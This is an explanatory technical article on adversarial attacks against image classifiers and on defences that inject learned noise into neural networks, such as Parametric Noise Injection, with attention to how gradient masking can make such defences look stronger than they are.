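# Trained noise inside neural networks as a defence against adversarial examples, and how to test it

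## Adversarial attacks and the scoring of a classifier that uses noise

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A change too small for a person to notice can make such a network classify a photograph of a cat as a hen. One family of defences adds random numbers to the network's input, internal activations or weights every time it classifies an image, in the hope that an attacker cannot tailor the alteration to a network that keeps changing. Since 2018, some of these defences have learned the size of the noise together with the rest of the network. The noise may make a network harder to fool, or it may only make the network harder to test, and telling which requires some knowledge of how the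 attacks work.

### The threat model

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is close to the original x under some measure of distance and that the classifier labels wrongly. A threat model specifies how close x′ must be and what the attacker knows.

The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. The attacker may change every value by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is an L∞ limit, because the L∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance.

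A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and how the defence works in full. For a random defence, Athalye and colleagues also give the attacker the distribution of the noise, but not the values the defence will draw at test time. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs, or a substitute model to practise on.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that attacks can only put an upper bound on robustness. If an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the limit or the attack was too weak to find one, and the score is the same in both cases.

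### How the attacks work

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The loss is the number that training drives down; it is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. Its gradient tells the attacker, for each of the 3,072 values, whether raising that value would raise the loss and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, moves every value by the full limit in whichever direction the gradient favours:

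$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the true label and L for the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why so small a change can do so much. Take a single unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image at the usual limit that comes to about 96 times the average weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel: with weights of similar magnitude, the typical shift grows only with the square root of n, and comes to about 1.7 times the average weight. So random noise is a poor stand-in for an attack, and training on it teaches a network little about resisting one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM at a limit of 0.25 fooled their undefended network on 89.4%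 of images. After training with random noise of the same size on the inputs the figure was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, and after training on FGSM images it was 17.9%. (The noise was there in training only, so this was no test of noise at prediction time.)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

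The projection Π clips each value to within ε of the original. Attackers usually start from a random point within that limit. PGD-7 takes seven steps and PGD-20 takes twenty. The extra steps make PGD much stronger than single-step FGSM. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) reports that an undefended ResNet-20, a small standard image network, had 92.1% accuracy on clean images, 14.1% under FGSM and zero under PGD-7.

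Four other attacks recur in the literature on noisy defences:

- The C&W attack, from Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that works. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty, which it computes from the network's raw class scores and which vanishes once the image has crossed into the wrong class. Testers therefore often report its result as an average distance.
- A transfer attack crafts the adversarial image on one model and submits it to another. It often works, because networks trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses.
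- ZOO needs no substitute. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate the gradient along a direction v from two queries, as (f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)) / 2h for a small h, where f is a score that they compute from the model's outputs. A full gradient for one CIFAR-10 image would take 6,144 queries, so the attack works on a few values at a time.
- The Square attack also uses only output scores, but estimates no gradient. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps the ones that raise the loss.

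### Adversarial training

The standard defence trains the network on attacked images, which the training procedure generates afresh at every step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. No one can solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD, using seven steps of size 2/255 for CIFAR-10. When they trained networks on FGSM images with large perturbation limits, the networks overfitted to those images and had no robustness to PGD.

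Their larger CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Transfer attacks were much less effective, leaving 64.2% accuracy on PGD-7 images made using an independently trained copy of the network. Adversarial training is the natural baseline for a noisy defence, especially since many such defences include it. Evaluations need to show that adding noise improves on adversarial training alone.

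### What changes when the classifier is random

For any fixed draw z of the noise, the network is deterministic and has its own gradient and adversarial examples. An attacker who knew which z the defence was about to use would attack that network. But the attacker computes gradients on some draws and the defence makes its prediction on another, so the perturbation has to work on a version of the network whose gradients the attacker has not computed.

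The result for a single image is then no longer a plain right or wrong. The classifier may label the same attacked image correctly on seven tries out of ten. Robust accuracy becomes an expectation over the test images, over the attacker's draws z and over the defender's draw z′:

$$\mathrm{RA} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{z'}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{\,c(x+\delta(x,y,z);\,z') = y\,\}\Big]$$

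The indicator **1** equals one when the prediction is correct and zero otherwise. Testers estimate the expectation by running the evaluation several times. Rakin and colleagues give the mean and spread of five trials. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used ten, and attacked even the images that the classifier had got wrong before any attack, because on the next draw it might get them right. (An attacker who may submit the same image many times needs only one bad draw, which calls for a different score.)

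The attacker's proper target is the expected loss. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks it directly. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so at every PGD step the attacker takes T fresh draws and averages:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y;\, z_t)\Big)\Big)$$

The price is computation. PGD-20 with T = 25 needs 500 gradient computations per image where plain PGD-20 needs 20.

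An example shows how averaging helps the attacker. Suppose the expected loss has a gradient of +0.2 with respect to one colour value, and the noise adds a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Five draws might give gradients of −0.9, +1.4, +0.3, −0.6 and +0.8. An attacker who has only the draw of −0.9 lowers the colour value, which reduces the expected loss instead of raising it. The average of the five draws is +0.2, which has the right sign.

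Now let the noise be Gaussian, let the loss be linear in the perturbation, and let every value in the image have an average gradient of this size in one direction or the other. A single step of size ε then has these effects:

| Draws averaged | Chance that a given value moves the wrong way | Share of the attainable rise in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 10 | 26% | 47% |
| 25 | 16% | 68% |
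| 100 | 2% | 95% |

The noise in this example gives no protection, because when the loss is averaged over many draws, any perturbation changes it exactly as much as it would without noise. But an attack that uses only one draw does about a sixth of the possible damage, so a tester who ran only that attack would wrongly report a large gain in robustness.

Stochastic activation pruning, a defence that sets randomly chosen activations to zero, failed in a similar way. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients from ten random draws per step, fixed a numerical fault in the gradient computation, and reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at the 0.031 limit. The attack also needs fresh draws. A defence that randomly resized and padded its input kept 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, against its designers'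 strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of random patterns. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack overfitted to its fixed set, and they reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% with EOT.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is the general name for this failure, in which adversarial examples exist within the limit but the gradient does not lead the attack to them. Athalye and colleagues call masking that results from a defence's design "obfuscated gradients", and distinguish three forms.

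*Shattered gradients* are gradients that are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step that is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. One example is thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when they computed gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%, below what adversarial training achieved alone.

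*Stochastic gradients* come from randomness at test time, and an attack that uses only one random draw estimates the true gradient inaccurately. Trained noise falls into this category, though it may also have other effects.

*Vanishing or exploding gradients* arise when a defence runs its input through many iterations of computation before classifying it, so that the gradient through all of them shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large.

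Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference whose white-box robustness had been claimed but not mathematically proved. They found that seven relied on gradient masking, and broke six of these completely and one in part.

### The five warning signs

The same paper lists five kinds of behaviour that suggest masking:

1. One-step attacks such as FGSM do better than iterative ones such as PGD.
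2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
3. Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images.
4. Random sampling within the limit finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
5. A larger limit does not raise the attack's success rate.

Each of these signs is close to impossible if the attack works properly. With no limit on the perturbation, for instance, an attacker can replace the whole image. Any one of the signs is therefore good evidence that something is wrong with the test. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not catch every case, but researchers proposing later defences began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that their tests were sound. Rakin and colleagues concluded that Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), which learns one noise scale per layer, showed none of the five, though for random sampling they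 gave only an argument and reported no search.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, then used PNI as a counterexample. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a larger standard network, on 100 ImageNet classes with a limit of 4/255. Under PGD-10, it scored 50.9% without noise and 60.6% with PNI on the weights. When the attack averaged 25 draws per step, the PNI network fell to 44.5%, below the score without noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 PNI models they trained, including six built on a transformer, a different type of network, where the attack averaged only five draws. The direction of the result is hard to dispute, although no single network went through both tests, since the clean checklist comes from Rakin's CIFAR-10 models and the EOT result from ImageNet models.

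A defence can pass all five checks and still owe its gain to masking, because the checks compare one attack with another, or with itself at a different setting, and noise that weakens every attack leaves their order unchanged. In the earlier numerical example, the noise gives no real protection. PGD uses a new draw of the noise at each step, so some of the noise cancels out across steps. Seven steps of 2/255 from the original image achieve about 24% of the attainable rise in loss, against 16% for FGSM. PGD is therefore stronger than FGSM, as the checks require, even though it misses about three quarters of the attainable rise. A larger perturbation limit still raises the loss in proportion, and a large enough limit fools the network on every image. Random perturbations do not raise the loss on average.

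The remaining check, a comparison with black-box attacks, could reveal the masking, but only if the black-box attack is strong. ZOO also works from noisy scores, and dividing a noisy difference by a small 2h magnifies the noise. The strength of a transfer attack depends on how closely the substitute's gradients match the target's.

Part of the problem is that the checks give only a yes-or-no result. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes metrics for the degree of gradient masking, which suit a defence whose noise hides only some of the damage.

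Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but warn that some masking may still go undetected. Zhang and colleagues found such a case in a defence that adds noise to copies of the image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers. On 100 CIFAR-10 test images, it kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks. PGD with 500 steps reduced that to 54.0%. Accuracy fell the most in a single step, to 32.6%, when they crafted the images on a version of the model that replaced its unusual rule for combining layers with a plain average. Adding EOT at first lowered accuracy by only another five points; more draws, a different loss function and a second attack brought the final figure to 10.9%. Both the noise and the combining rule were masking gradients, and averaging over draws would not have removed the masking caused by the rule.

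They also ran a check that does not depend on comparing attacks. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack from the defence's own evaluation on the modified network. A sound attack should find nearly all of these examples, but this one found 60%.

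## The design choices, and why ordinary training removes the noise

Designers set the noise by hand before anyone trained it. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) introduced Random Self-Ensemble (RSE), which puts a "noise layer" in front of every convolution, the operation that slides small filters across an image to pick up local patterns. The layer adds a new Gaussian random number to each value that passes through it, both in training and at test time. To classify an image, the network runs several times with new noise each time, adds up the class probabilities and picks the class with the largest total. Each draw of noise gives a slightly different network, so RSE works like an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined, but needs the memory of only one model.

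RSE has two noise settings, one for the input image and one for every later layer. For VGG-16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.2 on the input, where colour values run from 0 to 1, and 0.1 at the later layers. The input noise is more than six times the usual attack limit of 0.031. They compared four pairs of settings, starting with no noise, and chose the noisiest. For a second architecture, ResNeXt, they used 0.1 throughout.

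RSE was tested against a C&W attack adapted to its randomness. The attack's constant c sets how much distortion is allowed in exchange for a misclassification. At c = 0.03, RSE with 50 draws kept 86.1% accuracy, compared with 8.9% for the undefended network. At c = 0.2, RSE's accuracy fell to 34.8%. Adversarial training with PGD did slightly better than RSE but took about ten times as long to train.

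The defence needed noise in both training and testing. A network with noise only at test time classified about 20% of clean images correctly, and one with noise only in training lost accuracy even under weak attacks. Liu and colleagues kept the noise on at test time both to improve accuracy by averaging over draws and "to perturb the gradient to fool gradient-based attacks", which is close to a definition of gradient masking.

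### The choices

The later designs keep RSE's basic idea but change where the noise goes, how finely training sets it, and which images the network trains on. PNI learns one noise scale per layer. Adv-BNN trains on attacked images and uses a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights. *Learn2Perturb* (Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues, 2020) learns a separate noise scale for each feature, meaning each element of a layer's output. WCA-Net, introduced in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2021), learns how the noise on different features should vary together.

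| Design | Where the noise enters | How finely it is set | Training images | What decides the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | Input and activations | Two values, set by hand | Clean | Average of 50 draws |
| PNI | Weights; input or activations in variants | One learned scale per layer | Clean and attacked | One draw |
| Adv-BNN | Weights | One learned spread per weight | Attacked | Average of several draws |
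| Learn2Perturb | Activations | One learned scale per feature | Clean and attacked | One draw |
| WCA-Net | Features just before the final layer | Learned covariance matrix | Clean | One draw |

All five keep the noise on at test time. None has a component that sets the noise level for each image, so the noise is input-independent. PNI on activations is a partial exception because its learned scale multiplies the standard deviation of the activations, so an image that produces widely spread activations gets more noise.

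The designs differ greatly in how many noise parameters training has to fit. PNI on a ResNet-20 has 20 noise scales, one for each layer with weights. WCA-Net reduces the features to 32 for a ten-class problem, and a full covariance matrix for 32 features has 528 free parameters. Separate scales keep each feature's noise independent, while a covariance matrix can make two features tend to rise together, or one tend to fall as the other rises.

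Researchers disagree about where noise works best. Rakin and colleagues trained ResNet-20 adversarially with PNI in different places and measured accuracy under PGD-7. Accuracy was 45.9% with noise on the weights, 43.6% or 43.8% with noise on the activations, and 43.3% with noise on the input, against 39.1% with no noise. Noise on both weights and activations did no better than noise on activations alone. But the attack did not average over random draws of the noise, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each kind of noise disrupts the attack.

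Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their C&W tests, a network with noisy activations was much more robust than one with noisy weights. They point out that activations outnumber weights by about ten to one and have standard deviations about ten times as large, so a network can tolerate more noise in its activations. Adding noise of only 0.02 to the weights of a network trained without it reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

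Whether to average over noise draws at test time is just as unsettled. For RSE, averaging 50 draws gave about 8 percentage points higher accuracy than a single draw under weak attacks, but lower accuracy under strong ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that once most draws give the wrong class, a vote will be wrong too, while a single draw may still be right by chance. Eustratiadis and colleagues use one draw, and found that averaging ten lowered WCA-Net's accuracy under PGD from 71.4% to 68.8%.

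### How training reaches the noise scale

Training adjusts each parameter using backpropagation, which calculates how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. This requires a derivative at every step of the computation. An instruction such as "draw a number from a Gaussian with standard deviation s" doesn't provide one, because it gives no formula connecting the number drawn to s.

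The reparameterisation trick supplies the formula. The program draws η from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and multiplies it by the scale:

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + s\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here v is the clean value and ṽ the noisy one. The result has the same distribution as before, but s now appears in ordinary arithmetic. If backpropagation treats η as a constant, the derivative of ṽ with respect to s is just η, and the gradient for a scale that many values share is a sum:

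$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde v_i}\,\eta_i$$

Training raises the scale s when the noise on a given draw pushed the values in a helpful direction, and lowers it when the noise pushed them in a harmful one. For correlated noise, s is replaced by a lower triangular matrix A, which multiplies a vector of standard normal draws. The noise then has covariance AAᵀ, which is a valid covariance matrix for any A.

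### Why the scale falls

On average, the harmful pushes win. The simplest place to see this is a classifier with two classes and one output, the logit, whose sign decides the class. Let m be the margin, which is the logit with its sign arranged so that a positive value means a correct answer. The logistic loss is

$$\ell(m) = \log\big(1 + e^{-m}\big)$$

This function is convex, which means that its graph curves upwards everywhere. Jensen's inequality says that for a convex function, the average of the outputs is at least the output at the average. Noise on the logit has mean zero, so it leaves the average margin at m, and

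$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\ell(m + s\eta)\big] \;\ge\; \ell(m)$$

Noise can therefore only raise the expected loss. The expected loss is also convex in the noise scale s, because it is an average of functions that are each convex in s. Its minimum is at s = 0, so it keeps rising as s grows. Gradient descent on the expected loss therefore reduces s from any positive starting value, whether the classifier classifies the image correctly or not.

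Suppose the network already classifies an image well, with a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127 without noise. With unit noise, a draw of η = +1 raises the margin to 3 and reduces the loss by 0.078, to 0.049. A draw of −1 lowers the margin to 1 and increases the loss by 0.186, to 0.313. The average of the two losses is 0.181, which is higher than the loss without noise because lowering the margin changes the loss more than raising it by the same amount.

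For Gaussian noise, a second-order Taylor expansion gives nearly the same answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\ell(m + s\eta)\big] \approx \ell(m) + \frac{s^2}{2}\,\ell''(m), \qquad \ell''(m) = p(1-p)$$

At a margin of 2, the network gives the true class a probability p of 0.881, so the curvature ℓ″ of the loss is 0.105. With s = 1, the noise adds 0.052 to the loss, for a total of 0.179. Exact integration gives 0.183.

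The same approximation shows how fast the scale falls. Its slope with respect to s is s·ℓ″(m), or 0.105 here. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the margin fixed, each step removes about 1% of the current scale, so a scale of 1 falls to about 0.005 after 500 steps. Real training also raises the margins, which reduces the slope. At a margin of 5 the curvature is about a sixteenth of its value at 2, so a little noise may remain in a confident network because it adds little to the loss.

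Nothing here depends on having two classes. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for ten or a hundred classes, is convex in the logits too.

Liu and colleagues had already derived a version of the second-order term for RSE, and treated it as a benefit. RSE fixes the noise level by hand, so training can reduce the extra loss only by reducing the curvature, which makes the network less sensitive to small changes. Once s is trainable, training can remove the extra loss more easily by shrinking s, which does nothing for robustness.

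Rakin and colleagues saw this happen when they started every PNI scale on a ResNet-20 at 0.25 and trained on clean images. All 20 scales finished between 0.001 and 0.009, and accuracy under PGD was 0%. They had exempted the scales from weight decay, a standard penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, so that was not the cause. They attributed the shrinkage to training's tendency to overfit the training set. The derivation suggests that the scales would shrink even without overfitting, because the inequality holds for each image and would still hold with unlimited data.

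### Noise deeper in the network

The proof is exact only when every operation between the noise and the loss is linear. WCA-Net meets this condition because it adds its noise just before the final linear layer. With the rest of the network fixed, minimising its classification loss always reduces the noise.

Noise added earlier in a network passes through nonlinear steps, so the loss may not be convex in the noise, and adding noise can lower it. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation function, passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose, for example, that a ReLU receives 0 and the margin is twice its output. Without noise, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. With noise of +1 or −1, half the draws give a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127, and the other half still give 0.693, so the average loss falls to 0.410. Liu and colleagues handled this problem by assuming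 convexity, which real networks don't satisfy.

The ReLU in this example is badly set, though, and training could do better by raising its input to 1 and dropping the noise. A version of this argument holds in general for noise on weights. The expected loss is an average over draws of the noise, so at least one draw must do as well as the average or better. Adding that draw to the original weights gives another fixed set of weights, so some network without noise matches or beats the noisy one on the training loss, whatever the shape of the loss. Such a network always exists, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to move towards it from every starting point. Close to a minimum it usually will, because the loss there does not curve downwards in any direction of the weights, so to second order, small noise can't reduce it.

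I would expect noise on activations to behave similarly, but neither argument covers it fully.

 

Jeddi and colleagues also report that, with an ordinary loss, the noise parameters converge to zero and the injected noise eventually stops having an effect.

### Three kinds of remedy

Since the ordinary loss favours no noise, every trained-noise design needs something that pushes the other way.

PNI, Adv-BNN and Learn2Perturb all train on attacked images. Noise can lower the loss on these images, but whether that reflects real robustness depends on where the noise is added. Noise on the logit shifts each draw's score without changing which perturbations do the most harm. The expected loss rises with the noise scale on clean images, on attacked images, and even under the worst possible perturbation. More logit noise can therefore lower the adversarial training loss only by making the attack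 miss the worst perturbation. Noise deeper in the network may have a real advantage, because different draws can be vulnerable to different perturbations and the attacker must choose one before the draw. But it can also lower the loss by making the attack's gradients less useful, and the training loss looks the same in both cases.

Another remedy is to reward noise during training. Learn2Perturb adds a loss term that favours larger noise scales, and WCA-Net adds one that favours noise aligned with the final layer's weights. Eustratiadis and colleagues also describe SE-SNN, which rewards the noise's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. A reward brings back some of the hand-tuning that learning the noise was meant to replace. In the logit example, with a reward of γ per unit of scale, the scale s would stop falling where 0.105s = γ, so doubling γ would double the noise.

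The simplest remedy is a lower limit on the noise scale. Learn2Perturb also has one, and resets any scale that falls below it. If a scale is at the limit when training ends, its value was set by hand rather than learned.

### The case for setting noise by hand

Rakin and colleagues argue that choosing each layer's noise level by hand is impractical. With 20 layers and four candidate values for each, there are about a trillion combinations. RSE avoids the problem by using two values for the whole network, and Dziedzic and Krishnan defend that approach. They rebuilt RSE under the name RobustNet and used the standard deviation of each layer's input to gauge how much noise the layer could tolerate. They chose 0.2 for the first layer and 0.1 for the rest on CIFAR-10, and 0.08 and 0.07 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When they trained the noise scales as PNI does, training usually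 lowered them too far and left the network much less robust. They report this in one sentence, without figures.

Their experiments compared the defences on ResNet-20. The C&W attack ran for 200 iterations, with c between 0 and 100. PGD ran for 40 or 100 steps, and for 1,000 in some tests. They used EOT to modify the attacks on the noisy networks. At c = 0.4, the C&W attack needed an average L2 distortion of 0.63 to fool RobustNet and 0.57 to fool an adversarially trained network without noise. Under PGD, adversarial training and PNI both beat RobustNet. Adversarial training combined with hand-set noise (0.1 at every layer on CIFAR-10) beat PNI in most of their tests under both attacks.

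That last result is the best evidence for hand-tuning, but the two networks also differ in where the noise was added. PNI added it to the weights and the hand-tuned network added it to the activations, which Dziedzic and Krishnan consider the better place, so the location alone could explain the advantage. Some of RobustNet's apparent robustness was also due to masking. Averaging ten noise draws per PGD step cut its accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and Dziedzic and Krishnan concluded that its noise was obscuring the gradients.

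Results from Jeddi and colleagues support the claim that trained noise shrinks. They found that PNI's average noise on a larger network converged close to zero, even with adversarial training. The papers on learned noise offer little evidence on whether hand-tuned noise is better. Rakin, Jeddi and Eustratiadis and their colleagues all list RSE at 40% under PGD, below their own designs, but that figure is for a ResNeXt without adversarial training, while their own models are ResNets. None of them compares learned and hand-tuned noise in the same layers of the same network, with the same training images and the same attack.

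## Parametric Noise Injection, one learned noise scale per layer

Rakin, He and Fan released PNI as a preprint in 2018 and presented it in 2019 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. They claimed that it improved on plain adversarial training for both clean and attacked images. On ResNet-20, accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points on clean images and by 6.8 points under PGD-7. Their tables also show that when they switch the noise off, accuracy under PGD-7 is lower than with plain adversarial training.

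### How training fits the noise

PNI works on a tensor, an array of numbers such as the weights of one layer. It replaces each value v with a noisy one:

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the values in that tensor, so α is a relative noise scale. At α = 0.1, the noise has a tenth of the spread of the weights. This means that training cannot drown out the noise by making all the weights larger, because the noise grows with them. (The preprint's formula for σ leaves out the square, but *noise_layer.py*, the code for a PNI layer, computes an ordinary standard deviation.)

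The default version, PNI-W, adds noise to the weights of every convolution and of the final layer. The 20 scales of a ResNet-20 add almost nothing to its roughly 270,000 parameters. The gradient for α is the sum given earlier for any shared scale, except that each η now has standard deviation σ. The optimiser updates α in the same way as any weight, using momentum, which carries over part of the previous update:

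$$V \leftarrow mV + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}, \qquad \alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \lambda V$$

Here m is the momentum setting and λ is the learning rate. Each α starts at 0.25 and has no weight decay. The code doesn't limit the size or sign of α, but the sign has no effect because the Gaussian is symmetric. The code draws new noise each time the network processes a batch, so all the images in a batch share one set of noisy weights, and a seven-step attack uses a different set at each step.

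The loss gives equal weight to clean and attacked images:

$$L_{\text{ens}} = \tfrac12 L(\text{clean}) + \tfrac12 L(\text{attacked})$$

PGD-7 generates the attacked images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. During training, it pushes each image away from the label the network gives the clean version, rather than from the true label. He, Rakin and Fan (2019) explain in their code repository, *CVPR 2019 PNI*, that this prevents label leaking, in which attacked images carry traces of the true label that the network can learn to exploit. By default, the code starts adversarial training after five passes over the data.

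Rakin and colleagues expected α to settle at a moderate value, because too much noise would hurt accuracy on both clean and attacked images, and too little would do nothing to discourage overfitting. Lower accuracy does raise the loss, so training has a reason to keep α from growing too large. But no term in the loss rewards a network for avoiding overfitting, so any upward push on α has to come from the attacked images.

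### Three training runs

Rakin and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 with PNI-W in three ways.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, noise left out of the attack | Adversarial training, noise in the attack too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.11% | 71.00% | 84.89% |
| FGSM | 14.08% | 26.34% | 54.48% |
| PGD-7 | 0.00% | 18.11% | 45.94% |
| Largest α | 0.009 | 5.856 | 0.771 |
| Layers with α above 0.02 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

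Plain adversarial training, with no PNI at all, gave 83.84% on clean images, 46.55% under FGSM and 39.14% under PGD-7.

Ordinary training shrank the noise to almost nothing. In the second run, the fifth layer ended with noise nearly six times as widely spread as its weights, while the other 19 noise scales finished at 0.006 or less. Rakin and colleagues suspected exploding gradients. The training set-up may also have favoured large noise, because the attack targeted the noise-free network but the noisy one then classified the attacked images. Any noise that made the two networks differ would therefore make the attack less harmful. The network probably still classified 71% of clean images correctly because a ResNet adds the input of each pair of convolutions to their output, which lets information bypass a noisy layer.

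In the third run, the attack's gradients also passed through the noisy weights. This removed the worst of the mismatch, but the network still drew new noise for the final classification, so noise that made the attack fail could still lower the training loss.

Most of the noise in this third network is in the fifth layer. The first five layers finished with scales of 0.146, 0.081, 0.049, 0.097 and 0.771. Three middle layers finished between 0.023 and 0.033, and the other twelve, including the last seven, fell below 0.01. Only the fifth layer's scale ended above its starting value of 0.25. The noise in that layer has 59% of the variance of its weights, compared with about 2% in the next noisiest layer. The same layer's scale grew uncontrollably in the second run.

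The repository includes two finer versions of PNI-W. One scale per channel (a filter in a layer) raised PGD accuracy to 48.40%, and one scale per weight raised it to 49.07% but cut clean accuracy to 80.69%. Popovic and colleagues tried both on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255, where the network without noise scored 50.9% under PGD-10. One scale per channel scored 60.4% under plain PGD-10 and 42.6% when the attack averaged 25 draws. One scale per weight scored 63.4% and 48.0%. Even with finer control of the noise, both versions beat the network without noise under plain PGD-10 but fell below that 50.9% when the attack averaged draws.

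### Switching the noise off

Rakin and colleagues also tested their trained networks with the noise disabled during both the attack and the prediction. This makes the network deterministic, so random gradients can't misdirect the attack, and the score measures how training with noise affected the weights.

| Where PNI adds noise (ResNet-20) | PGD-7, noise on | PGD-7, noise off |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 45.94% | 31.45% |
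| Network input | 43.25% | 34.87% |
| Layer outputs | 43.83% | 33.93% |
| Layer inputs | 43.63% | 33.53% |
| Weights and layer outputs | 43.57% | 33.23% |
| Weights and layer inputs | 43.80% | 33.30% |
| No PNI, adversarial training only | – | 39.14% |

With its noise turned off, every version is less robust than plain adversarial training. Weight noise gives the best score while it is on and the worst once it is off, and input noise does the opposite. Rakin and colleagues preferred weight noise and suggested that it works better because it acts on every connection separately instead of on every output. But the extra 2 points or so can't come from better weights, because that network's weights are the least robust of all.

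The PNI-W network scored 85.48% on clean images without noise and 84.89% with it, so clean accuracy provides no evidence that the network needs noise to work properly. Compared with plain adversarial training, PNI-W produced weights that classify 1.6 points more clean images correctly and 7.7 points fewer attacked ones. Weaker training attacks would have this effect. If noise spoils some of the gradients during training, the network learns from milder adversarial examples, so it loses less clean accuracy and gains less robustness. A different loss for the baseline could also have this effect, but that is less likely because the repository trains both networks with the same script and changes only the model.

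The whole gain on ResNet-20 therefore comes from randomness at test time. Switching from the baseline to PNI's weights with the noise off loses 7.7 points, and turning the noise on adds 14.5, for a net gain of 6.8. The test does not show how much of the 14.5 is real protection rather than masking.

The PNI network's score changes by 14.5 points when the noise is turned off, which rules out the more benign possibility that the noise is too small to affect PGD. By contrast, *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports that most defences which randomly transform the input have too little randomness to withstand even standard PGD.

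Rakin and colleagues had everything they needed for a simple further test, crafting the images with the noise off and then classifying them with the noise on, but they did not report it. If accuracy stayed near 31%, the noise would be giving almost no protection. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), which proposes a defence that switches at random between paths through a network, includes this test under the name "fixed randomness". An attack crafted without noise can also be stronger than one crafted with it. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) attacked classifiers that vote over many noisy copies of an image, and found that using a gradient from a single noisy copy did less damage than ordinary PGD on the underlying network.

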